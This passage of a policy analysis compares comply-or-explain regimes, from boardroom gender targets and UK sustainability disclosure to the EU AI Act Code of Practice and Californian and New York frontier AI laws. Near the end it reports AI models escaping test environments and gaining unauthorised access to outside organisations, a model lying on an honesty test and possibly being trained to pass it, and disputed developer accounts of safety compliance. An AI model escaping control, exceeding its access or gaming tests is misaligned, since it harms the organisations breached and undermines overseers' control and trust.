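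In 2011 Lord Davies, in a government-commissioned review, asked Britain's FTSE 100 companies to increase the share of women on their boards to 25 per cent by 2015. He also said the government should reserve the right to impose stricter measures if companies did not respond. Later reviews raised the target to 33 per cent and then 40. The FCA made the 40 per cent target a formal comply-or-explain rule only in 2022, when companies had nearly reached it.

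| Country | Rule | Women on boards before | Women on boards later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (public limited companies) | 40% quota, with dissolution as the final penalty | 9% in 2003 | about 40% in 2009 |
| France (largest listed companies) | 40% quota, in a 2011 law | about 12% in 2010 | about 45% in 2020 |
| UK (FTSE 100) | Targets of 25%, 33% and 40% | 12.5% in 2011 | 26% in 2015, about 40% in early 2023 |
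| Spain (largest listed companies) | 40% target by 2015, in a 2007 law with no penalty | about 6% in 2007 | about 20% in 2015 |

Women's share of board seats rose by about five percentage points a year in Norway, a little over three in France and a little over two in Britain. British companies reached the same level as Norwegian ones but took twice as long. Spanish companies got only halfway to a target set by Spanish law. Targets seem to depend on sustained pressure, which in Britain came partly from published annual progress reports, investors, and ministers who kept mentioning quotas.

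Around 2023, women held roughly 40 per cent of board seats at the largest listed companies in EU countries with binding quotas, 34 per cent in countries with softer measures and 17 per cent in countries with neither, according to the European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency. If the measures alone explained these differences, softer measures achieved almost three-quarters of the increase that quotas did. But countries where the public already wanted more women in senior jobs were probably more likely to adopt a measure, so the 17 per cent is not a fair estimate of what the others would have achieved without one.

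Quotas may also have costs that targets avoid. Ahern and Dittmar found that Norwegian share prices fell when the government announced the quota, and that the companies most affected lost value over the following years. They attributed the losses to younger, less experienced boards. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn later reexamined the evidence and found no significant effect on value. In a global study, Fauver, Hung and colleagues concluded that reforms to boardroom gender diversity benefited shareholders on average, although studies of single countries gave mixed results.

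The EU has since combined the two approaches. Under a 2022 directive, women should hold 40 per cent of non-executive seats at large listed companies, or 33 per cent of all board seats, by June 2026. A company that misses the objective must explain why, describe what it is doing about it and choose between candidates using clear criteria set in advance. Member states must penalise companies that ignore these duties, but a company that follows the procedure faces no penalty for missing the objective. The directive therefore backs the duty to explain with legal penalties, whereas a governance code usually leaves shareholders to enforce it.

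### The Nasdaq rule and the limits of a regulator's power

American courts have overturned both a quota and a comply-or-explain rule for boards. In 2018 California passed a law requiring listed companies based in the state to have at least one woman director, and up to three on larger boards by the end of 2021, or face fines. In 2022 a state judge ruled that the law violated the equal protection clause of California's constitution.

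The Nasdaq stock exchange had chosen a softer rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approved in August 2021. Most companies listed on Nasdaq would need at least two diverse directors, including one woman and one person who was from an underrepresented racial minority or identified as LGBTQ+, or would have to explain why they did not. Nasdaq said it would check whether a company had given an explanation but would not judge it, so a company could have satisfied the rule by writing that it disagreed with it.

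On 11 December 2024 the full Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit still struck down the SEC's approval of the rule, by nine votes to eight. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC can approve an exchange's rule only if it serves the purposes of the Act. The majority read the Act as mainly intended to prevent fraud, manipulation and speculation and to remove barriers to competition, and saw no real connection between these purposes and the race, sex or sexuality of directors. It did not accept that a disclosure rule falls within the Act merely because some investors want the information.

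Courts struck down California's quota because of what it required, and Nasdaq's rule because the SEC lacked the power to approve it. Supporters often recommend comply-or-explain as a way to act without legislation. That has worked in Britain because Parliament gave the FCA broad powers over listed companies. A regulator with narrower powers can lose in court even when its rule requires only an explanation.

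The Nasdaq rule provides almost no evidence about how companies behave. Companies had until the end of 2023 to have one diverse director or explain why they did not, and the second requirement would not have applied until the end of 2025 at the earliest.

### Mauritius and "apply and explain"

Mauritius kept its governance code rather than turning it into law, but removed the option of simply declaring compliance. It had adopted a comply-or-explain code in 2004. Companies complied fairly well over the first few years, but some published no statement and many explanations were brief and uninformative. Companies also tended to follow the easier provisions and ignore inconvenient ones, such as those on disclosing pay policy. In 2015 the collapse of the BAI Group, a large local conglomerate, exposed weaknesses in governance, auditing and regulation.

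The 2016 code has eight principles, and the organisations it covers must apply all of them and explain how. They must also explain any material deviation from the more detailed guidance. Before the reform, companies had to explain only their departures from the code.

*Exploring The Quality Of Corporate Governance Disclosure Under An 'Apply And Explain' Regime* graded 86 annual reports for 2018–19 and 2019–20 on three of the characteristics that Shrives and Brennan had developed for British explanations. The best company scored four times as high as the worst on specificity. Only about half of the companies made full use of a dedicated governance report and explained themselves principle by principle. Some disclosures were symbolic, expressing commitment to a principle but describing little of what the company did. The paper concluded that the regime's promised benefits had not yet materialised.

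The researchers did not grade reports from before 2016 in the same way, so their scores can't show whether explanations got better or worse. The scores do show that companies can write boilerplate about how they follow a principle as easily as about why they depart from a provision. The reports also had the same audience as before. Two of Mauritius's largest shareholders control around half of the listed companies, and local directors come from a small business community and often sit on several boards. Even with better explanations to read, other shareholders would still struggle to act on a bad one. Mauritius has since introduced a scorecard to measure companies' progress.

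### The UK's decision on sustainability reporting

In September 2026 the FCA chose comply-or-explain over a binding rule for listed companies' disclosures on climate change and other sustainability matters. Unlike the governance code's provisions, the sustainability standards recommend disclosures, so a company that departs from them explains why it has withheld information.

The UK had used comply-or-explain for climate reporting since accounting periods beginning in 2021. Companies reported against the recommendations of the now-disbanded international Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) or explained why they had not. In January 2026 the FCA proposed replacing these recommendations with two new UK standards, S2 for climate and S1 for other sustainability risks and opportunities. S2 would have been mandatory, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, except for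 Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers, customers and other parts of its value chain.

The final rules removed the mandate.

| What a company discloses | January 2026 proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Climate information under S2, except Scope 3 | Mandatory | Disclose or explain |
| Scope 3 emissions | Disclose or explain, after one year's relief | Disclose or explain, after one year's relief |
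| Wider sustainability information under S1 | Disclose or explain, after two years' relief | Disclose or explain, after two years' relief |

According to the FCA's *Aligning listed issuers' sustainability disclosures with international standards* (2026), the rules apply to accounting periods starting on or after 1 January 2027, and companies will first report under them in 2028.

Some parts remain compulsory. A company that leaves out any S2 disclosures must summarise the unmet requirements, give its reasons and describe any steps it is taking to meet them. Under S1, it must name the risks or opportunities it has identified but not reported on, give its reasons and describe any steps it plans. If it has identified none, it must say so. Every company must also state where readers can find its disclosures and whether a third party has checked them. If one has, it must name the checker, the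 standards used and the level of assurance.

The FCA gave way to companies' concerns about cost. *UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies* (Seers, 2026) reported that responses to the consultation had questioned whether a mandate was proportionate and whether it would harm the UK's competitiveness. The European Union had weakened its own rules, and the United States had abandoned plans for any. The Investor Relations Society, whose members work for listed companies, warned in its response, *Aligning listed issuers’ sustainability disclosures with international standards (CP26/5)*, that the UK risked moving "faster and harder" than most comparable countries. The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, who read these disclosures, wanted more compulsion and objected to leaving even S1 on a comply-or-explain basis indefinitely.

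Seers also reported that, under the old rule, 92 per cent of the FTSE 350 annual reports for 2025 that the FCA reviewed complied with the TCFD recommendations. If that rate held across the index, a mandate could have changed the reporting of only about 28 companies. But those are probably the companies with the most to hide or the least capacity to report, and a mandate is mainly meant for them. The new standards are also more demanding than the TCFD recommendations, so compliance with them could be lower.

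Comply-or-explain is also not the only reason for the high rate. The Companies Act 2006 separately requires some UK companies to publish climate information, as the law firm HSF Kramer pointed out. Those duties, which began with accounting periods starting on or after 6 April 2022, are broadly in line with the TCFD, according to Mondaq. Many large companies therefore had a legal reason to produce much of the information anyway. The Act also includes a form of comply-or-explain, because directors may omit some of the disclosures if they explain why they reasonably believe that readers don't need them to understand the business.

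The new listing rule is weaker than the old TCFD rule in one small respect. The old rule required a company that left something out to say when it expected to be able to disclose it. The FCA's new rule requires the company to describe any steps it plans to take, but not to give a date for them. An investor who reads that a company is "working towards" reporting its Scope 3 emissions will therefore have no deadline to hold it to.

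## Comply-or-explain in frontier AI law

Frontier AI developers now have legal duties in Europe and the United States to account for how they manage severe risks. In the EU, a developer can show that it meets its duties by following an outside code, or explain how it meets them another way. Neither California's law nor New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, provides such a code. Both require large developers to write their own safety frameworks and allow the state to penalise them for breaking those frameworks.

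### The EU's duties and the two ways to meet them

Developers must comply with the AI Act's duties and cannot instead explain why they have not. Under Article 53, any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document it (with some exemptions for open-source models), adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

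The EU Code of Practice adds detail to Article 55, which does not list the tests to run or define how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts drafted the Code, and in August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Signatories promise, for example, to define in advance the level of risk at which they would not release a model, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

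Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a developer rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Most leading developers signed the Code, and Meta is the best-known exception.

Paragraphs 94 to 96 of the guidelines describe how the Commission will treat the two groups. For signatories, it will concentrate on checking whether they follow the Code. Other developers have to report their measures to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and explain how those measures meet the Act. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares what the developer does with each measure in the Code. Part of one might look like this (the developer is invented):

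| What the Code asks for | What the developer does | Why it considers this adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluators test the model | Only its own staff test the model | The testers report to the board, not to the product team, and had 30 working days |
| Keys that decrypt the stored model sit on a Trusted Platform Module, a tamper-resistant chip | It keeps the keys in a separate hardware vault | A thief would have to break into the vault as well as the server |
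| The developer reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days | The same | No gap |

The first two rows resemble a British company's explanation for departing from a provision, and anyone comparing them with the Code can see what is missing. But the AI developer, unlike Softcat's board, has to persuade a regulator that its alternative meets a legal duty. The EU rule is therefore "comply or prove an equivalent", like the British code on legionella.

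The EU version is milder than the British one because the AI Act does not presume that a developer outside the Code has broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the developer infringed the Act intentionally or negligently.

Explaining is still more work than signing. According to the guidelines, developers that have not signed the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. The Commission may also count commitments under the Code in a developer's favour when it sets a fine, though the guidelines do not specify by how much. For a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so a 10% reduction would be worth up to €60 million.

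Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that visibly heavier scrutiny of non-signatories would give them a reason to sign. It could also create the same pressure to comply that David Mayhew complained of in British boardrooms. A developer with a better method than the Code's might drop that method to avoid the questions. The guidelines do not bind developers, though, and they mention the gap analysis only as an example, so a developer could make its case in some other form.

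### What following the Code proves

Samwald and colleagues write that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Official European standards will have a stronger effect once they exist, because a developer that meets them is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The guidelines describe the Code as a temporary tool until those standards exist.

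Following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the AI Act, because the EU's legislators imposed the duties and the experts who drafted the Code could only suggest ways to meet them. For example, a signatory might run every evaluation set out in the Code, and a user might then find a simple way around the model's safeguards that none of the evaluations covered. The Commission could still conclude that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk under Article 55. The developer could appeal, and the EU's Court of Justice, which neither the Code nor the guidelines can bind, would have the final word on what the Act means.

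In practice, adhering to the Code probably gives a developer considerable protection. The Commission judged the Code adequate and has promised to focus on adherence to it, so it would look inconsistent if it fined a developer for doing what the Code recommends. The greater legal risk for a signatory is probably a finding that it did not follow the Code.

### Reasons that signatories must give

A signatory has less freedom than a British listed company, because the EU Code has no general permission to depart and explain. Signatories promise to carry out the measures. Many of the measures are loosely worded, however, with terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", and in several places a signatory may do something different if it justifies its choice:

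- **Security.** A signatory may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must justify the replacement in its Model Report, the safety report it prepares for each new model.
- **Outside evaluators.** If no independent evaluator took part, the Model Report must justify that by reference to one of two permitted exceptions.
- **Similar models.** A signatory can skip some of the work for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed, but it must show that the model meets the Code's criteria for similarity.
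- **Its own safety framework.** At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether it has followed its framework, record any lapses with the reasons for them, and plan how to put them right.
- **Choice of method.** A signatory must keep a record of why it chose a particular method and give it to the AI Office on request.

The invented developer could have signed the Code and kept its hardware vault, justifying the vault in its Model Report instead of in a gap analysis. Provision 5 of the UK Code, on engaging with the workforce, works similarly. But a signatory cannot reject the objective itself. A signatory that considered encryption unnecessary for its stored models would break the Code, however well it explained its view.

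Signatories also have to give reasons even when they comply fully. Every Model Report must contain a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, and must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This is closer to "apply and explain" than to comply-or-explain, and it risks producing the same boilerplate that researchers found in Mauritius. The list of conditions partly guards against this. If a developer writes that its reasoning depends on outsiders being unable to remove the model's safeguards, and someone removes them a month later, the developer has to update the report.

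Signatories must send the AI Office their safety framework and any updates to it, but the Code does not expressly require them to send the annual assessment in which they record their lapses, so the AI Office might have to ask for it.

### Who reads the reasons

The explanations go to the AI Office and mostly stay there. Signatories must give it each Model Report, normally by the time they release the model, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. They must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information from it. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but it does not have to give the reasons for any departure. Article 78 of the Act also requires the Commission to protect business secrets in what it collects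 from developers outside the Code.

Keeping explanations secret has some advantages. Publishing an honest account of a developer's weakest security measures would help thieves, and developers cannot copy explanations they cannot read. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the reasons developers give. A former employee or university researcher who might recognise a false claim will never see it. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, but they must do so without having read the developer's explanation.

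Almost everything then depends on the AI Office, which has far more power than a company's shareholders. According to Christoph, it can first demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and finally require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. During an investigation, a developer can offer voluntary commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding on that developer alone.

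The office's capacity to read what it receives is less certain. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the size of its evaluation unit in July. Around 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. The AI Office covers far fewer companies than a large investor, but it must judge technical claims about models that the developers understand far better than it does. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

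Pour Demain and other organisations made a related point in an open letter to EU leaders. According to the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. It is much easier to check from a document how long a company's chair has served than how hard the company tried to break its own model.

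### Own frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no outside code for developers to follow. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the AI evaluation organisation METR, the law's main duties fall on developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it deals with catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

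The law requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. It does not name a standard, or require the developer to follow one or to list the recommendations it rejects. A developer could probably comply with a paragraph naming a few standards that it "considers", which would leave readers with no list to check the framework against.

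A developer also cannot excuse a departure from its own framework by explaining it. If it skips a test that the framework promises, it has broken the law, even if its reasons are excellent. It can change the framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This is the nearest thing in the law to comply-or-explain, with the developer's previous policy as the benchmark. The developer can rewrite that benchmark, however, whereas Softcat's board cannot rewrite Provision 19 of the UK Corporate Governance Code.

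SB 53 can therefore reward modest promises, as California's older law on privacy policies does. Publicity may offset this, since critics can compare frameworks and embarrass a developer whose framework is vague. SB 53 also separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the published text some legal weight. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could pay at most $1 million in penalties for one violation in California, compared with up to $600 million in the EU.

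New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Kodama and Chen describe two main differences. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and their frameworks must be more detailed. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Requiring detail makes it harder to write an empty framework, but developers still decide what to promise. As in California, they must describe how they use outside standards but do not have to justify ignoring them.

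### One release under each regime

Consider an invented developer that releases its most capable model yet without any independent outside evaluation.

A developer that has signed the EU Code's safety chapter can rely on only two exceptions to external evaluation, and neither covers time pressure. The first applies if the new model is as safe as one the developer has already assessed, which requires it to score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not matter for risk. A developer's most capable model will rarely qualify. The second applies if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

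The search exception could become an easy excuse, since qualified evaluators are scarce and the guidelines include a commitment to consider that scarcity. But a signatory that uses it must still give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, so the exception only delays outside scrutiny.

The Act itself does not require a developer outside the Code to use an external evaluator. Article 55 requires an evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and the Act's preamble mentions internal or independent external testing as ways to do this. A developer that relied on its own tests would have to explain why they were enough. Its staff have an interest in the release, so the AI Office would probably want to know who could have stopped it.

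In California, the developer has to publish a report when it releases the model that summarises the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can write that there were none and give no reason. Releasing the model without an outside evaluation breaks the law if the developer promised one for every new model in its framework, but is lawful if it wrote only that it "may engage third parties where appropriate".

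| Regime | What the developer must say | Who receives it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, signed the safety chapter | Why the model is similar to a safe one, or how its search for an evaluator failed | The AI Office, in confidence | Questions, an official evaluation, an order to restrict or withdraw the model, and a fine if the developer broke the Act |
| EU, outside the Code | How its own testing meets the Act, perhaps in a gap analysis | The AI Office, in confidence | The same, with more questions likely and no credit for commitments under the Code |
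| California | That no outside evaluator took part, without a reason | The public | Up to $1 million if the framework promised an evaluation, otherwise nothing |
| New York, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat, on similar conditions |

Californians would learn that nobody outside the company had tested the model, but not the reason. The company would have to explain itself to the AI Office, but the European public might not even learn that there had been no outside testing. A British-style rule would have required the developer to publish both the departure and the reasons for it.

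A developer that operates in both the EU and California has to satisfy both regimes, so the AI Office can compare the developer's confidential explanation with its public report in California. European journalists and researchers can also use the public report to question the developer, but they cannot make it answer.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and its procedural rules, the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), came into force eight days later. Under these rules, officials who evaluate a model can ask for its source code and its weights, the numbers that training produces. They can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily block a model before it opens formal proceedings. A developer accused of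 breaking the AI Act gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office expected developers to have signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. It asked those with systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later listed the topics of the requests as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The AI Office therefore seems to be asking about the kind of departure in the example.

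The requests followed two serious incidents disclosed over the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers to get their "house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

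Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents. According to Constantin, who cites Euronews, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission also convened its scientific panel to discuss models escaping their developers' control. In November, Uuk summarised a report that the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

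The AI Office read an account, judged it inadequate and asked again, which is already more persistent questioning than most company boards get about a departure from a governance code. But it did so after hacks that made headlines around the world, so the case shows little about how closely it reads a routine Model Report or gap analysis. Outsiders also cannot judge the companies' replies, because the Commission has not published them.

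The incidents may fall outside the Act because both happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The guidelines give the Commission some support, since they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

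The Code is clearer than the Act on this point. Its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the two companies may have broken a promise that the Commission cannot enforce, because it can fine developers only for breaching the Act. The Commission could still treat the companies less favourably as signatories, for example by asking for more evidence that they follow the Code.

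As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines. Stanciuc relays Bloomberg's report that the Commission was preparing to open cases against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. Any penalty is likely to take much longer. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

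## How AI developers have justified departures so far

Most large Western developers chose to follow the EU Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had shrunk to 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta never signed. TechInformed noted that the first list included no Chinese companies.

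Signing is voluntary, so a developer that stays out owes the public no reason. Meta and xAI volunteered theirs.

### Meta's and xAI's reasons

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI, that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also thought the Code would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe.

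These reasons do badly on the tests researchers apply to British and Dutch companies. None concerns Meta in particular, so any developer could have given them. Seidl and colleagues would have counted them as objections to the provision itself. Fresenius, which objected to publishing each manager's pay, at least named the recommendation it rejected, whereas Kaplan rejected three chapters of measures without naming a single measure. A lawyer could check his claim that the Code exceeds the Act only after guessing which measures he meant.

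Kaplan also offered no alternative, although Meta had published its own safety framework five months earlier. Meta could have argued that this framework achieved the same aims as the Code's safety chapter, and readers could then have compared the two.

Google signed but gave more specific objections. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that would slow approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. xAI's position was somewhere in between. It supported the safety chapter, called the copyright provisions overreach and said that other parts would harm innovation. xAI made clear which chapters it rejected, but not what it does about copyright instead.

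It would be unfair to treat a few sentences on social media as either company's full explanation. Developers outside the Code have to explain to the AI Office how they meet the Act, and Meta may have sent a detailed gap analysis that it is not obliged to publish. METR (2025) wrote an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. Outsiders could compare a real company's framework with it to look for gaps.

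### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) did something similar on a larger scale, with a stricter benchmark than the Code. It scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, giving 780 marks, and published the quotation and reasoning behind each mark so that others could disagree with it. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

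The median framework scored 18 per cent. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51 per cent, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
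| Treatment of risks, such as security and safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 28% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 51% |

The peer ceiling is the more useful number for judging excuses, because a developer with no internal audit of its safety decisions can't easily argue that such audits are impractical for AI companies if a competitor has promised one. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated risk officer. The ceiling for analysis is low, which suggests that developers could not have improved much there by copying each other. None had a good method for setting the maximum risk it would accept, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on that point.

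A low score is not a departure, however, because no developer had agreed to the criteria. The criteria adapt practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance, through an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the researchers. A developer could reasonably reply that a young industry cannot yet calculate risks the way nuclear engineers do, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may be stronger or weaker than actual practice. A company that runs excellent tests but writes little about them would score badly.

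The scores are also from 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed the documents they rely on.

### Why vague commitments hide departures

Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Suppose a developer promises to consider a pause, as appropriate, if a model becomes severely dangerous. If the model proves very good at writing malware and executives briefly discuss a pause but decide against it, the developer has kept its promise and has no departure to explain. An outsider could not show a breach even with the minutes of the meeting.

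Several developers also defined acceptable risk relative to their competitors, so the standard can fall if competitors take more risk, even when the text stays the same. Others promised to develop safeguards later, which gives outsiders nothing to check until the safeguards exist. Some commitments became weaker when companies revised their frameworks, and without a log of changes and reasons, a reader can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

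xAI is a good example of what happens when a promise is precise. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. Anyone could see the departure, and xAI had to give a reason, which was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

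That reason is specific and easy to understand, but it is weak, as Gallagher argues, because a coding model that acts on its own may do more damage by lying than a chatbot would. xAI's next controversial score was 49 per cent, for Grok 4.1 Thinking, just inside the limit. The limit may have worked, xAI may have trained the model to pass the test, or the score may have been luck.

Google's commitment was more open to interpretation. It had promised new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. When pressed, it added that it had run further safety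 evaluations and that these confirmed the launch was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think had already been running on that model.

If Gallagher is right, Google's reason was untrue. If not, the dispute is about whether a score that more than doubles is "material" and whether better performance in a special mode counts as an update to the model. Most people would find the first question easy to answer, but they might find the second harder.

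### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the lower of two danger levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This level covers models that could, for example, automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI applied it as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

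The dispute is about what OpenAI then had to do. A table in the framework lists the risks at each level in one column and the safeguards in another, and two entries for High cybersecurity capability are relevant.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
| Safeguards | Protections against misalignment, to a High standard, for large-scale internal deployment |

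Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and long-range autonomy means it can carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' safety policies. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without these protections. If so, the release would also have broken California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

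OpenAI replied that the protections are necessary only when a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. It made this point in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, where it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, that internal experts agreed, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

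OpenAI's reading has some merit. The safeguards exist to reduce the risk in the neighbouring column, and if that risk arises only with autonomy, a model without autonomy doesn't pose it. The safeguards column's heading, "guidelines", also supports this reading.

But the entry in the safeguards column has no such condition, and other parts of the framework count against OpenAI. The framework lists arguments that the company can make in a safeguards report, which is meant to show that the protections are good enough. One of them is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously, so OpenAI could have written a report on misalignment that made this argument with evidence. On the company's later reading, a model without autonomy would need no such report, and the argument would have little use. A blog post from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already identified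 cybersecurity as the only category that triggered this kind of safeguard. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and two commentators whom Gallagher cites, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, all thought the wording was clear, and they are probably right.

OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also thin. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to the card, the US government's AI testing centre also watched the model make new findings after tens of hours of cybersecurity analysis. The centre's experts may have been guiding the model, so this does not prove long-range autonomy, but it is a reason to want more detail on how OpenAI's internal experts reached their judgement.

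OpenAI named the commitment and was fairly open about what it was doing instead. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks. A British board that explained a long-serving chair this fully would probably be rated well for candour. But OpenAI did not acknowledge that it had departed from the commitment, and it published the note when it released the model, so nobody outside the company could question its new reading of the commitment beforehand.

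No public authority has settled the matter. A spokesperson for California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Stelling and colleagues had already pointed out that it was legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

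### After the attack on Hugging Face

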